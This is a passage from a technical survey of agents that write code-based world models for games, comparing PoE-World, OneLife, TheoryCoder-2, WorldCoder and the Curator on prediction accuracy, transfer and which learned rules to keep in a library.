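| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with the replay check scored highest every time, though by as little as 0.6 points. It used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as text alone. The program without the check scored lower than text in three of the four rows. A better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of version. Each cell is one run of 25 games. The last column also changes the code's structure, so the gain can't be credited to the replay check alone.

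The results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, allow a rough comparison across studies:

| Set-up | Score | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone, in the Twin study | 61.1% | 13 of 25 |
| Codex alone, in the Schema study | 62.3% | 15 of 25 |
| Twin | 93.3% | 23 of 25 |
| Rodionov, text only | 96.0% | 25 of 25 |
| Schema | 96.7% | 25 of 25 |
| Rodionov, program with replay check | 98.8% | 25 of 25 |

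The text-only agent also ran in Codex, yet it scored about 34 points more than Codex alone did in the other two studies. Extra attempts are an unlikely explanation, because it finished the games in 41% fewer actions than the human players. Its prompts, which included instructions to write a model of the game and to give an analysis after each failed attempt, may matter more. No experiment isolates their effect, but the gap suggests that comparisons with Codex alone overstate what the program itself contributes.

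The scores may also reflect prior knowledge of the games. Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and that its training data may have included them, but Skoutnev and colleagues report that the data ends in February 2026, a month before the games appeared. The games that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, withholds from general release are a better test. Zeng and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra's scores on these games as 62.7% in the basic set-up, which provides no tools, and 99.9% in a set-up with an adapter for the model's provider. A strong model can evidently learn many of these games without being required to write a program.

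### Between levels and between games

All these agents carry what they learn from one level to the next, but this transfer is limited because the levels of a game share their rules. Both of Rodionov's studies start each game with a new agent and an empty workspace. Twin starts each game with an empty record and a program that predicts no change. Zeng and colleagues describe a workspace that persists across levels, but report no experiment in which a program from one game helps with another. WorldCoder's Minigrid curriculum comes closer to that kind of reuse across games.

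Onoda and colleagues trained a neural world model on recordings of some ARC-AGI-3 games and tested its predictions on others. With its weights frozen, the model learned to predict few of the new games' mechanisms. When it updated its weights after every step, it reached the target of 70% average accuracy on half of the mechanisms within 36 occurrences. Each update mixed recent steps with older ones, which makes forgetting less likely. By contrast, replaying a program against its full history identifies exactly which steps the revised program no longer predicts correctly.

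## Can a world model be assembled from small rules that carry over separately?

When a language model repairs one rule in a long program, it can break another, as happened to WorldCoder's turning rules and to the piece-selection code in one of Schema's runs. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes hundreds of short programs instead of one long one. Each short program, or expert, predicts one aspect of the next state, and the system multiplies the predictions together to form a "product of experts" (PoE). An expert that is correct on its own should stay correct when the same objects appear in a new arrangement.

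### Multiplying the predictions

PoE-World models Atari games. An object detector turns each frame into a list of objects with positions and velocities. Two experts for a platform game could look like this:

```python
def left_on_platform(objects, action):
    if action == "LEFT":
        for player in objects["player"]:
            if any(player.touches(p) for p in objects["platform"]):
                player.velocity_x = -2
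    return objects

def stop_at_wall(objects, action):
    for player in objects["player"]:
        if any(player.touches(w) for w in objects["wall"]):
            player.velocity_x = 0
    return objects
```

Each expert sets one feature of one type of object. PoE-World turns the value it sets into a probability distribution that peaks at that value and gives every other value a little probability. Without those small probabilities, one wrong expert could rule out the true outcome, because the experts' probabilities are multiplied together. If an expert's condition doesn't hold, or the expert doesn't set a feature, PoE-World gives every value of that feature the same probability, so the expert has no effect on the product.

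Write $h_t$ for all observations and actions up to and including time $t$, and $x$ for one feature of the next observation, such as the player's horizontal velocity. With $p_i$ for the prediction of expert $i$ and $\theta_i$ for its weight, the combined probability that $x$ takes the value $v$ is

$$P_\theta(x=v\mid h_t)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\prod_i p_i(x=v\mid h_t)^{\theta_i}$$

where $Z_x$ makes the probabilities of all possible values add up to 1. PoE-World treats the features as independent, so the probability of the whole next observation is the product of the probabilities of its features.

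Suppose the player presses LEFT on a platform while touching a wall, and only two velocities are possible. Expert A is `left_on_platform` and expert B is `stop_at_wall`, with these invented numbers:

| Velocity | A, weight 1 | B, weight 0.5 | Product | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × √0.2 ≈ 0.402 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × √0.8 ≈ 0.089 | 0.18 |

Expert A alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for moving left. Expert B gives odds of 1 to 4, which its weight of 0.5 changes to 1 to 2, so the combined odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. If B had a weight of 1, the probability would drop to 0.69. At a weight of 0.01, B would barely matter, and the probability would be 0.899.

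### Writing, weighting and removing experts

PoE-World starts from a short recording of someone playing. A language model, GPT-4o, receives a few frames at a time and lists possible causes for each change, for example that touching a ladder gives the player a certain vertical velocity. It then turns each cause into a function, called an expert. Ten modules, each with its own prompt, cover different kinds of change, such as passive movement, contact between objects, and objects that appear or vanish. One module prompts the model for four possible reasons for the changes in a single step, so many of the experts are bound to be wrong.

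The weights sort them out. PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded frames most probable:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{observation } t+1\mid h_t)$$

PoE-World penalizes large weights and fits them with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method suited to small data sets and few parameters. It then deletes every expert with a weight below 0.01. This removes rules that don't help predict the current recordings, but it doesn't test whether a rule is worth storing long term. When new observations arrive, PoE-World writes more experts and refits all the weights, which would include those of any experts a person had added.

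PoE-World has no fit condition. In their conference slides, Piriyakulkij and colleagues explain that Atari games are too noisy for a test that rewards only perfect predictions, so they use probabilities even where the game is deterministic. Contradictory records therefore don't stop the system. In the example of the door whose lock changed after twenty successes, two opposing experts could together fit all the records. After the first failure, they would predict that the key works about 20 times in 21, and that probability would fall as failures accumulated. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not test this behavior, but it follows from the fitting method.

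Blurred predictions can include impossible scenes, such as a player standing halfway inside a platform. PoE-World therefore also learns hard constraints, for example that the player's feet must be level with the top of the platform. It keeps a predicted scene if at least one constraint holds. Requiring all of them would be too strict, because a player who climbs down a ladder overlaps the platform. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the constraints raised the planner's successes from two to five in nine attempts, although the share of frames predicted exactly rose only from 30% to 31%. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints make bad predictions just good enough for long plans.

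### Rearranged Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

To test whether the rules carry over, Piriyakulkij and colleagues recorded fewer than 1,000 frames each of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The Montezuma's Revenge recording contains no rewards. They then built a new version of each game from the same kinds of objects. Pong-Alt layers three games of Pong on top of each other, so one paddle faces three opponents and three balls. Montezuma-Alt stacks three copies of the lower part of the first room, which adds ladders to climb and skulls to jump over on the way to the key.

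The agents got no recordings of the new versions, but they could train for up to 3,000 steps before the evaluation. WorldCoder received the same recordings and used PoE-World's planner. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponents' points when one side reaches 21 and the game ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, collecting the key earns 100 points.

| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma | Montezuma-Alt |
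|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World scored only slightly worse on Pong-Alt than on Pong, but it lost both games by a wide margin. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it and then scored far higher. On the new versions, PPO started from a network trained for 20 million steps on the original game. That network had won Pong by 17 points, yet after 100,000 more steps it scored only −18.66 on Pong-Alt. What it had learned carried over poorly at first, but with longer training the network finished 15 points ahead of PoE-World.

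The two scores of 100 overstate how reliable individual attempts were. The planner makes some random choices, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran it three times on each world model and counted the repeats as part of training. Five of nine individual attempts reached the key in the original version, and four of nine did in the new one.

Prediction accuracy gives a more direct view of the world models. These figures are for Montezuma's Revenge, and the test frames come from random play:

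| Measure | WorldCoder | PoE-World |
|---|---|---|
| Features of moving objects, recording | 75% | 93% |
| Features of moving objects, test frames | 58% | 76% |
| Features of moving objects, test frames of Montezuma-Alt | 65% | 83% |
| Whole frame exactly right, test frames | 10% | 31% |

On Montezuma-Alt, PoE-World predicted 43% of whole frames exactly. Its accuracy was higher in this new arrangement than in the original, though possibly only because random play there produces frames that are easier to predict. In Pong, all methods predicted random play about equally well, because a random player rarely hits the ball.

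### What the separation adds

The expert `left_on_platform` contains no coordinates. It loops over every player and checks every platform, so it works unchanged in a room with any number of platforms. But a rule inside one large program can carry over too. WorldCoder's rule for pushing boxes in Sokoban worked on levels with more boxes.

Separate experts are easier for an agent to learn and repair than a single large program. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so finding fifty short rules one at a time is easier than finding one program that contains all fifty. When a rule is wrong, PoE-World can lower its weight or delete it without touching the code of the others. Experts also have access to the whole history of the game. A new rule that depends on how long the player has been falling can compute that from the history, whereas a shared variable for falling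 time would have to be added to every expert. A drawback, which Bai and colleagues point out, is that the system keeps no lasting record of what the agent believes about things it can't see.

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines and included how platforms and ladders limit movement. WorldCoder's model had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly around the map, and in some versions gave the player bullets that don't exist in the game.

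That difference makes the transfer test harder to interpret. WorldCoder had no working model of the original Montezuma's Revenge, so its score of zero on the new version doesn't show that rules in one large program transfer badly. PoE-World also used probabilities and modules with prompts for particular kinds of change, and no experiment separates their effects from the effect of splitting up the program. Both new versions rearrange or multiply known objects, so the old rules stayed true.

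### Rules that interact

Small rules are hardest to combine when several apply at once. In the key-and-door grid, one expert might predict that moving right increases the agent's column by one, and another that a locked door blocks the way. If each gives its own outcome a probability of 0.9 and both have weight 1, their product gives the two outcomes equal probability. If the door rule has weight 2 instead, its outcome gets a probability of 0.9. A higher weight can therefore make an exception override a general rule. But each expert has the same weight in every situation, so if the order of priority varies between situations, some expert needs an extra condition.

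*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for going back to a single program, in which the order of the code settles which mechanism comes first. Dong and colleagues compared the two designs by holding one action for several frames (16 in Skiing, 8 in the other games) and checking whether the predicted position of the player was exactly right. In Montezuma's Revenge, for the actions the agent chose, PoE-World was right 0.3% of the time and Mind-Studio 48.7%. The two agents visited different states, however. On a fixed set of states from random play, the gap was smaller and the result varied by game:

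| Game | PoE-World | Mind-Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 23% | 16% |
| Skiing | 66% | 69% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5% | 16% |
| Assault | 33% | 98% |

Mind-Studio also received a file describing each game, which for Montezuma's Revenge included the coordinates of the walls. Without that file, its accuracy at predicting one step ahead in that game fell from 46% to 24%, so the order of the code doesn't fully explain its accuracy. Better predictions also didn't lead to more progress in Montezuma's Revenge. With the same language model choosing the actions, both systems reached five of eight subgoals, as did a version that looked ahead in the real game. PoE-World's own planner had not finished after eight hours, so the comparison covers only its predictions.

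A second problem comes from treating features as independent. Suppose an attempt to pick up a key works half the time, so the key is equally likely to end up in the agent's hand or on the floor. A model that predicts these two features separately gives a 25% chance that the key is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Learned hard constraints can remove only the impossible combinations they cover.

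The rules also depend on what the object detector finds. If it misses a ladder in a room, every rule about ladders fails there, however accurate. PoE-World uses OCAtari, which reads object positions from the game's memory but misses some objects and gets some outlines wrong. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, so they tested only two. They also wrote the function that determines whether two objects touch, which most of the printed experts rely on.

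### Rules with preconditions

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, which writes rules, called laws, with preconditions and effects like those of PDDL operators. For example, the law for mining stone applies when the player faces a stone and has a pickaxe, and it adds one stone to the inventory and changes the map tile. To predict a feature, OneLife also multiplies weighted predictions, but only from laws that predict that feature and whose preconditions hold.

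Khan and colleagues tested OneLife in a version of Crafter, a survival game with crafting, combat and creatures that move at random. The agent had a single episode to explore, with no rewards or goals. A language model wrote a law for each change the agent saw. The test was to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke a rule of the game. The last column gives the number of edits needed to turn the predicted state into the true one.

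| Method | True state ranked first | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weight fitting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no weight fitting | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

OneLife did better than the PoE-World variant in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still ranked a false state first more than 80% of the time. WorldCoder assumes that the world is deterministic, but this game isn't.

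Khan and colleagues attribute PoE-World's weaker result to noise from experts that don't apply but still add uniform predictions. A perfectly uniform prediction cancels out of the product, so that explanation is incomplete. Both versions used the same laws, so the difference lies somewhere in how they fit and combine the weights. The comparison also provides little evidence about PoE-World's own experts, because Khan and colleagues had to replace its Atari-specific prompts.

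The laws were good enough to compare plans. In each of three scenarios, OneLife simulated two ready-made plans and correctly identified which was better in the real game. In one scenario, a weak player could fight two zombies immediately or make a sword first. OneLife predicted 2.03 damage per second with the sword and 1.67 without it, while the true figures were 2.0 and 1.0.

A precondition specifies when a rule should carry over, but the agent can learn preconditions only from what it has seen. The printed law for making a stone pickaxe requires one wood and one stone but no crafting table, although the plans in the test scenarios build a table before making tools. The agent had probably never tried to make the pickaxe without a table. Khan and colleagues did not try the laws in a second game, so their results don't show how well such laws transfer.

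### From single moves to whole skills

Piriyakulkij and colleagues concluded from PoE-World that planning frame by frame is too hard and that agents need more abstract models. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) applies the product of experts to whole skills, such as reaching a particular ladder. In this system, AgentOWL, neural networks carry out the skills, and the experts predict which goals the agent will have achieved when a skill ends. Weight fitting starts by assuming that a skill changes its own goal and little else. PDDL's assumption is stricter, since an operator changes only what is listed in its effects.

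In one test, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a green one. Each block could start in one of four positions, and the agents trained on 15 of the 16 combinations. On the remaining combination, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts, while DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in 73%. AgentOWL had already learned to lift the red block from each of its positions and to place it at each of the green block's positions, so only the combination was new.

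A second test moved the starting point in the Atari game Private Eye. AgentOWL had previously mastered three goals, but from the new starting point it reached them in 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. After it received one more skill, for getting from the new starting point to the old one, it reached all three every time without further training, because the old skills still began from a familiar place.

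## Which learned rules should an agent keep in a library?

PoE-World drops a rule that doesn't help predict the current recordings, and WorldCoder keeps almost everything its language model has written. Neither system checks whether a rule is likely to be useful in the next environment. An agent that moves through many environments needs such a check to keep its library of rules from filling up with special cases. Researchers have mainly tested whether storing a rule makes the code shorter and whether it lets the agent reach more goals.

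### When a shared function pays for itself

WorldCoder's program for household tasks contained three functions that opened a container in exactly the same way. Suppose each copy of the opening code takes 40 tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. A programmer would put the code in one function and call it three times:

```python
def open_container(state, box):
    ...                              # 45 tokens, written once

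open_container(state, fridge)        # 6 tokens for each call
open_container(state, cabinet)
open_container(state, microwave)
```

The three copies take 3 × 40 = 120 tokens. The definition is a little longer than a copy because it needs a name and parameters, but with its three calls it takes only 45 + 3 × 6 = 63. In general, replacing $n$ copies of length $c$ with a definition of length $d$ and calls of length $k$ saves

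$$n(c-k)-d$$

tokens. In this example, the function would waste 11 tokens if the program used it once, and it saves 23 with two uses and 57 with three.

Library learning automates the choice of which rules to keep. The idea comes mainly from three systems that write programs. One of them, *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), solves a batch of programming tasks, then looks for the library that minimizes the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it. DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions from 109 tasks on lists of numbers. With that library, a program that sorts a list needs five function calls, compared with 32 in the starting language, where a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

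Stitch, the system that Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present, finds shared functions three to four orders of magnitude faster. It scores a candidate function $A$ on a collection of programs $P$ by

$$U(A)=\mathrm{cost}(P)-\mathrm{cost}(P \text{ rewritten with } A)-\mathrm{cost}(A)$$

which gives 120 − 18 − 45 = 57 for the container function. Stitch is fast because it compares only the form of the code. It doesn't notice that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number. DreamCoder's search is slower because it also considers other ways to divide each program into functions. One small example in the DreamCoder paper has about $10^{14}$ of them.

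*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with a language model. Stitch gives its functions names like `fn_42`, and the language model solved fewer tasks when it had to work with these names. LILO therefore has a language model write a readable name and a description for each function. It also rebuilds the library from the starting functions in every round, so a function that looked useful early on can drop out.

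Short code is also more likely to be general. The ARC-AGI-3 agent in *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prefers concise rules that reproduce every record, and it completed all 25 public games with a score of 100%. But length can't always decide between two rules. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit the records and are about equally long.

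A stored function can also slow the search for new programs, however short the function is. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of finding a program is roughly $\text{breadth}^{\text{depth}}$, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. With ten functions and a solution six calls long, there are a million combinations. Adding one function that shortens the solution to four calls reduces that to $11^4$, or about 15,000, but adding twenty that don't shorten it raises the number to $30^6$, or 729 million.

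### Stored functions that later programs don't use

A system that builds a library can improve its scores for other reasons. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems that store tools for solving mathematics problems. The first, introduced in *TroVE* (2024), lets a language model import a stored function, create a new one or ignore the library, and periodically deletes functions of little use. The second, LEGO-Prover, stores lemmas, which are small proved results that can be used in larger proofs. Papers on both systems had reported higher accuracy, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the systems extremely rarely reused what they had stored. Most of the gains seemed to come from letting the model correct its mistakes and from choosing answers that several attempts agreed on.

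*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked more closely at LEGO-Prover and counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two proofs. The results suggest that the system's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

Grid worlds that share keys and doors should offer more opportunities for reuse than a varied set of mathematics problems. Still, a higher score alone is weak evidence that a library is useful. It helps to compare the result with the same agent running with an empty library, as the TheoryCoder-2 study did.

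### TheoryCoder's hand-written operators

TheoryCoder, the 2025 system that plans with both PDDL and Python, uses the effect of each hand-written operator as an intermediate goal when it searches through its transition function. An operator such as "move to the flag" can stay the same across games, while the language model writes a transition function for each new game that defines what "up" and "left" do.

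For Sokoban, Ahmed and colleagues wrote a single operator, shown here without its type labels:

```
(:action push_to_hole
  :parameters   (?box)
  :precondition (unstored_box ?box)
  :effect       (and (not (unstored_box ?box))
                     (not (boxes_stuck))))
```

The last line keeps the planner from putting one box in a hole while pushing another into a corner, where it would get stuck. With this operator, planning the second level took 0.4 seconds instead of 150 seconds. Planning the first level took 25 seconds, while a search over single moves found no plan within 500 seconds. The language model had written a correct transition function on its first attempt, so the operator made planning faster but did not improve the predictions.

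Operators can also make repairs easier. TheoryCoder labels each recorded step with the operator it was carrying out. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players push words together to change the rules, a repair prompt might show that the error occurred while the agent was forming the rule "rock is flag". Without such labels, the language model sometimes overlooked errors. If a plan fails but no wrong prediction needs repair, TheoryCoder explores by trying operators whose preconditions hold.

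The transition function carried over as well. Over 13 levels of Baba Is You, TheoryCoder called the language model seven times, four of them on a level where rocks and a substance called goop destroy each other. With the resulting program, it solved all 40 levels of Baba Is AI, another version of the game, without further learning. Baba Is AI has fewer rules, so the program was transferred from a harder game to an easier one.

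### TheoryCoder-2 learns the operators

In TheoryCoder-2, from February 2026, the language model writes the operators and the Python tests for their predicates. In the first environment, it receives the state, a description of the game and a few toy examples, such as an "eat" operator whose effect is "eaten". In later environments, it can receive the existing operators and write only the starting conditions and the goal in PDDL. It adds operators when the existing ones aren't enough.

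People still supply much of the knowledge, so the language model is partly translating rules that they have already written down. For example, the description of BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with instructions such as "pick up the key", states that closed doors block the way, that the agent must face a key to pick it up, and that a locked door needs a key of the same colour.

Ahmed and colleagues counted the tokens that TheoryCoder-2 and three other agents used on 13 tasks. The other agents were WorldCoder, the reasoning model o4-mini planning directly without a world model, and a version of TheoryCoder-2 that started every task with an empty library and an empty transition function.

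| Task | TheoryCoder-2 | Empty library each time | WorldCoder | o4-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three navigation and pushing games | 48,286 | 51,055 | 132,129 | 11,299 |
| BabyAI: pick up a key | 8,588 | 8,588 | 18,013 | 2,405 |
| BabyAI: unlock a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 97,938 | 5,705 |
| BabyAI: combined skills 1 | 1,961 | 44,725 | 119,330 | 40,960 |
| BabyAI: combined skills 2 | 2,528 | 45,175 | 120,200 | 49,973 |
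| BabyAI: combined skills 3 | 2,454 | 45,017 | 120,375 | 29,791 |
| MiniHack: first room | 5,163 | 5,163 | 8,144 | 1,115 |
| MiniHack: three more rooms | 0 | 15,969 | 0 | 11,802 |
| MiniHack: kill a minotaur with a wand | 19,433 | 19,433 | 62,165 | 4,176 |
| All 13 tasks | 121,529 | 268,241 | 678,294 | 157,226 |

(The last row adds up the individual tasks. The total that Ahmed and colleagues print for WorldCoder, 437,719, leaves out two of the combined tasks.)

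Almost all of the token savings come from the combined BabyAI tasks, which take place in several rooms and require both picking up keys and unlocking doors. With operators for both skills in its library, TheoryCoder-2 needed about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens per task, compared with about 45,000 from scratch. However, the two practice tasks used to learn the skills and the first combined task together took 43,665 tokens. Learning the first combined task directly took about the same number, so the library began to save tokens only with the second combined task.

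Agents that used few tokens did not always succeed. Every agent failed the second combined task, including TheoryCoder-2, which used 2,528 tokens. Only TheoryCoder-2 solved both the first and the third. On the easiest tasks, o4-mini on its own used the fewest tokens.

Neither TheoryCoder-2 nor WorldCoder used any tokens in the three extra MiniHack rooms. The rooms differed in size, traps and monsters, but the goal was always to reach the staircase, so TheoryCoder-2 could reuse everything it had learned in the first room. WorldCoder's ordinary transition function therefore carried over to new rooms with the same goal just as well as TheoryCoder-2's library of operators. WorldCoder failed only the last MiniHack task, which needed a new skill.

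The predicate tests were the least reliable part of TheoryCoder-2's library. Some relied on the false assumption that an open door disappears from the state. Such a test can return "not open" for an open door, so the planner may never detect that it has reached its intermediate goal, even if the operator "open door" is correct. These errors depended on how the state data described doors, so an agent that reuses its tests in an environment with a different data format could have the same problem even if the doors work the same way.

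TheoryCoder-2 needed no filter for its operators because Ahmed and colleagues chose a sequence of tasks in which later tasks combined skills from earlier ones. In a less carefully chosen sequence, the language model would probably also propose operators that are useful only once.

### Keeping rules that make more goals reachable

*What Is Worth Representing?*, from September 2026, describes the Curator, a system that selects among proposed rules. The Curator keeps a rule if it lets the agent reach goals it could not reach before, and it subtracts a fixed penalty for every rule it stores. Its rules are PDDL operators and predicates, and each predicate comes with a Python test.

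A language model proposes a candidate rule and goals that might need it. A planner looks for ways to reach those goals, and a second component, the Actor, turns the plans into moves and carries them out. The system also tests some goals the agent could already reach, in case the new rule makes them harder. The score of a candidate $\sigma$ is

$$\hat V(\sigma)=q(\sigma)\sum_{g\in W(\sigma)}\bigl[\hat p(g\mid M\cup\{\sigma\})-\hat p(g\mid M)\bigr]-\lambda c_\sigma$$

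Here $M$ is the current set of rules, $W(\sigma)$ contains sampled goals that are unreachable now but that the candidate rule might make reachable, and $\hat p$ is the measured success rate. The factor $q(\sigma)$ estimates whether the rule is valid, $c_\sigma$ is a penalty on the rule, and $\lambda$ weights that penalty. A rule needs a positive score, at least three tests and a success rate of at least 70% to enter the library. The experiments used $c_\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$ for every rule, so long rules were penalized no more than short ones.

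Suppose the agent has no rule for picking things up. A general pick-up rule with an estimated validity of 0.9 raises the agent's success rate on each of three goals from 0 to 0.8, a total gain of 2.4. The rule's score is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.66, so the Curator keeps it. A second rule, which applies only to an object at position (4, 2), makes no further goals reachable once the general rule is in the library, so its score is −0.5. In the experiments, the Curator discarded `pickup_object_at_position_4_2`, although that rule had worked in its own tests, and kept `navigate_to_object_to_grab`.

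This test and the one based on code length can lead to different choices. The shared container function saves 57 tokens but makes no new goals reachable, because the agent could already open containers. A rule for a single unusual lock may be needed to reach a goal even if no other code uses it.

With exact scores and a small enough $\lambda$, the Curator's best-scoring set of rules is provably the one with the lowest total cost among those that reach as many goals as possible. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be smaller than $\Delta/C$, where $C$ is the total cost of all candidates and $\Delta$ is the difference between the most goals any set reaches and the next most. If $\Delta$ is 1 and there are ten candidates with a cost of 1 each, $\lambda$ must be below 0.1. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.5. At that value, reaching a goal that needs three new rules adds at most 1 to the score,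 but the rules subtract 1.5, so the Curator would leave them out unless they also helped with other goals.

Before the agent moves on, the Curator retests the rules on 50 sampled state-goal pairs. For each rule, it counts the goals that are reachable with that rule but not with the rest of the library alone. It can then remove rules that a later, more general rule has made redundant.

### Transfer with and without selection

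The Curator's main tests used BabyAI and a small grid version of the game Zelda with keys, doors and monsters. In BabyAI, the agents trained on four tasks in order: go to an object, pick one up, open a red door, and unlock a door. Four other tasks were held out. Zelda had three training levels and two held-out ones. Each agent's library stayed fixed during testing. Forward transfer is success on the next training task before the agent has trained on it. Backward transfer is success on earlier tasks with the final library. Held-out transfer is success on tasks outside the training sequence.

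The comparison included a version that kept every reliable rule. It used the same language model, proposals process and reliability checks as the Curator but did not select rules by the goals they made reachable. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Agent | BabyAI forward | BabyAI backward | BabyAI held-out | Zelda forward | Zelda backward | Zelda held-out |
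|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29 ± 13 | 33 ± 15 | 1 ± 0 | 3 ± 1 | 8 ± 5 | 3 ± 2 |
| WorldCoder | 4 ± 3 | 40 ± 10 | 12 ± 3 | 19 ± 3 | 36 ± 2 | 38 ± 2 |
| Keeps every reliable rule | 20 ± 11 | 24 ± 10 | 3 ± 1 | 7 ± 4 | 12 ± 2 | 6 ± 0 |
| Curator | 51 ± 19 | 61 ± 7 | 47 ± 13 | 24 ± 7 | 51 ± 6 | 48 ± 1 |

The last two rows give the best evidence for selection, because the two versions differ only in which rules they keep. Without selection, success on held-out tasks fell from 47% to 3% in BabyAI and from 48% to 6% in Zelda. Extra operators give the planner more combinations to search, and even a rule that passes the reliability check can make a plan fail. A plan with three steps that each work 70% of the time succeeds only 34% of the time. The experiment does not show how much each of these problems contributed.

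Later rules sometimes improved performance on earlier tasks. After the Curator learned the predicate "unlocked" in the last BabyAI task, it could state the preconditions of older operators more precisely, and its success rate at opening the red door rose. By contrast, WorldCoder's success rate at picking up objects fell from about 69% just after training on that task to about 10% two tasks later.

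In this test, WorldCoder kept its code from one task to the next, but its replay buffer was emptied each time. In WorldCoder's own transfer experiments, the old records stayed in the buffer, and the fit condition prevented repairs from contradicting them. Without those records, a repair for doors could break the rules for picking things up, and the error could go unnoticed. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from emptying the buffer and not from the lack of a library.

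WorldCoder's scores are also uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, WorldCoder did better than the Curator at forward transfer in Zelda, but the table shows WorldCoder at 19% and the Curator at 24%. The text also gives the Curator a lead of 15 to 30 percentage points on three of the four held-out BabyAI tasks, with both agents below 15% on the fourth. Those figures would put WorldCoder's BabyAI average above 20%, not at the table's 12%. The Curator would still be ahead, but by less than the table suggests.

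Only the Curator's library was frozen during the tests, and the Actor kept learning how moves change its surroundings. Both this study and the TheoryCoder-2 study were done by developers of systems that compete with WorldCoder, and they ran WorldCoder themselves. Both studies used small grid worlds, and the Curator's developers call their results preliminary.

### Why WorldCoder's code grows

The Curator study also measured how much code each system carried forward after each BabyAI task, in thousands of characters:

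| After training on | WorldCoder, transition function | WorldCoder, reward functions | Curator, all rules and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Pick up an object | 4.4 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Open a red door | 5.2 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlock a door | 4.3 | 20.4 | 9.2 |

At the end of the sequence, WorldCoder's code was 2.7 times as long as the Curator's. The ratio averaged 2.3 over the whole sequence, and in Zelda it was 1.6. The Curator also used fewer training tokens than WorldCoder, 5.1 million against 6.5 million in BabyAI and 2.9 million against 4.1 million in Zelda.

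WorldCoder's code grew only in its reward functions. The language model edits the transition function in place, so it stayed about the same length. But the model writes a separate reward function for each goal, such as "pick up the yellow box" and "pick up the grey box", even if the code differs only in the colour. The Curator can describe both goals with one predicate, "holding", applied to different objects. A shared function for picking up any named object would probably remove much of WorldCoder's repetition, even without a test for which rules to keep.

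The size comparison slightly favours the Curator, because it includes WorldCoder's transition function but not the Actor's learned model of movement. Still, WorldCoder's reward code alone was more than twice as long as the Curator's library.

### A relation that no training goal needed

Every agent succeeded less than 15% of the time on one held-out BabyAI task, which required putting one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. During training, the language model had proposed only goals about single objects or the agent itself, such as holding a key or unlocking a door. Even when it proposed a predicate for two objects being next to each other, no goal in the tests depended on that relation, so the predicate earned no score and the Curator discarded it.

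The missing predicate may be only part of the explanation. The Curator succeeded at least 45% of the time on another held-out task that required putting one object next to another. The failed task required two such relations at once and more moving of objects. The version without selection, which kept every reliable rule, also scored below 15% on it. The Curator's designers suggest proposing a wider variety of goals during training, so that a relation like "next to" can prove useful before the Curator decides whether to keep it.

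## How do people correct a world model, and how much work is it?

An agent that reuses old rules also reuses any mistakes in them. A person who notices a mistake can edit the code, describe the error to a language model that edits the code, or supply an example of the correct outcome. The studies that counted these corrections relied mostly on experts.

### One wrong rule, corrected three ways

Suppose the program for the key-and-door grid has lost a condition from its unlocking rule:

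```python
elif action == "unlock" and near_door:
    s["locked"] = False
```

Under this rule, the agent can unlock the door with empty hands. The planner therefore returns a six-action plan that skips the key: three moves to the door, unlock, and two moves to the goal. The agent would discover the mistake when the door stayed locked, but a person who reads the rule first can prevent the failed attempt.

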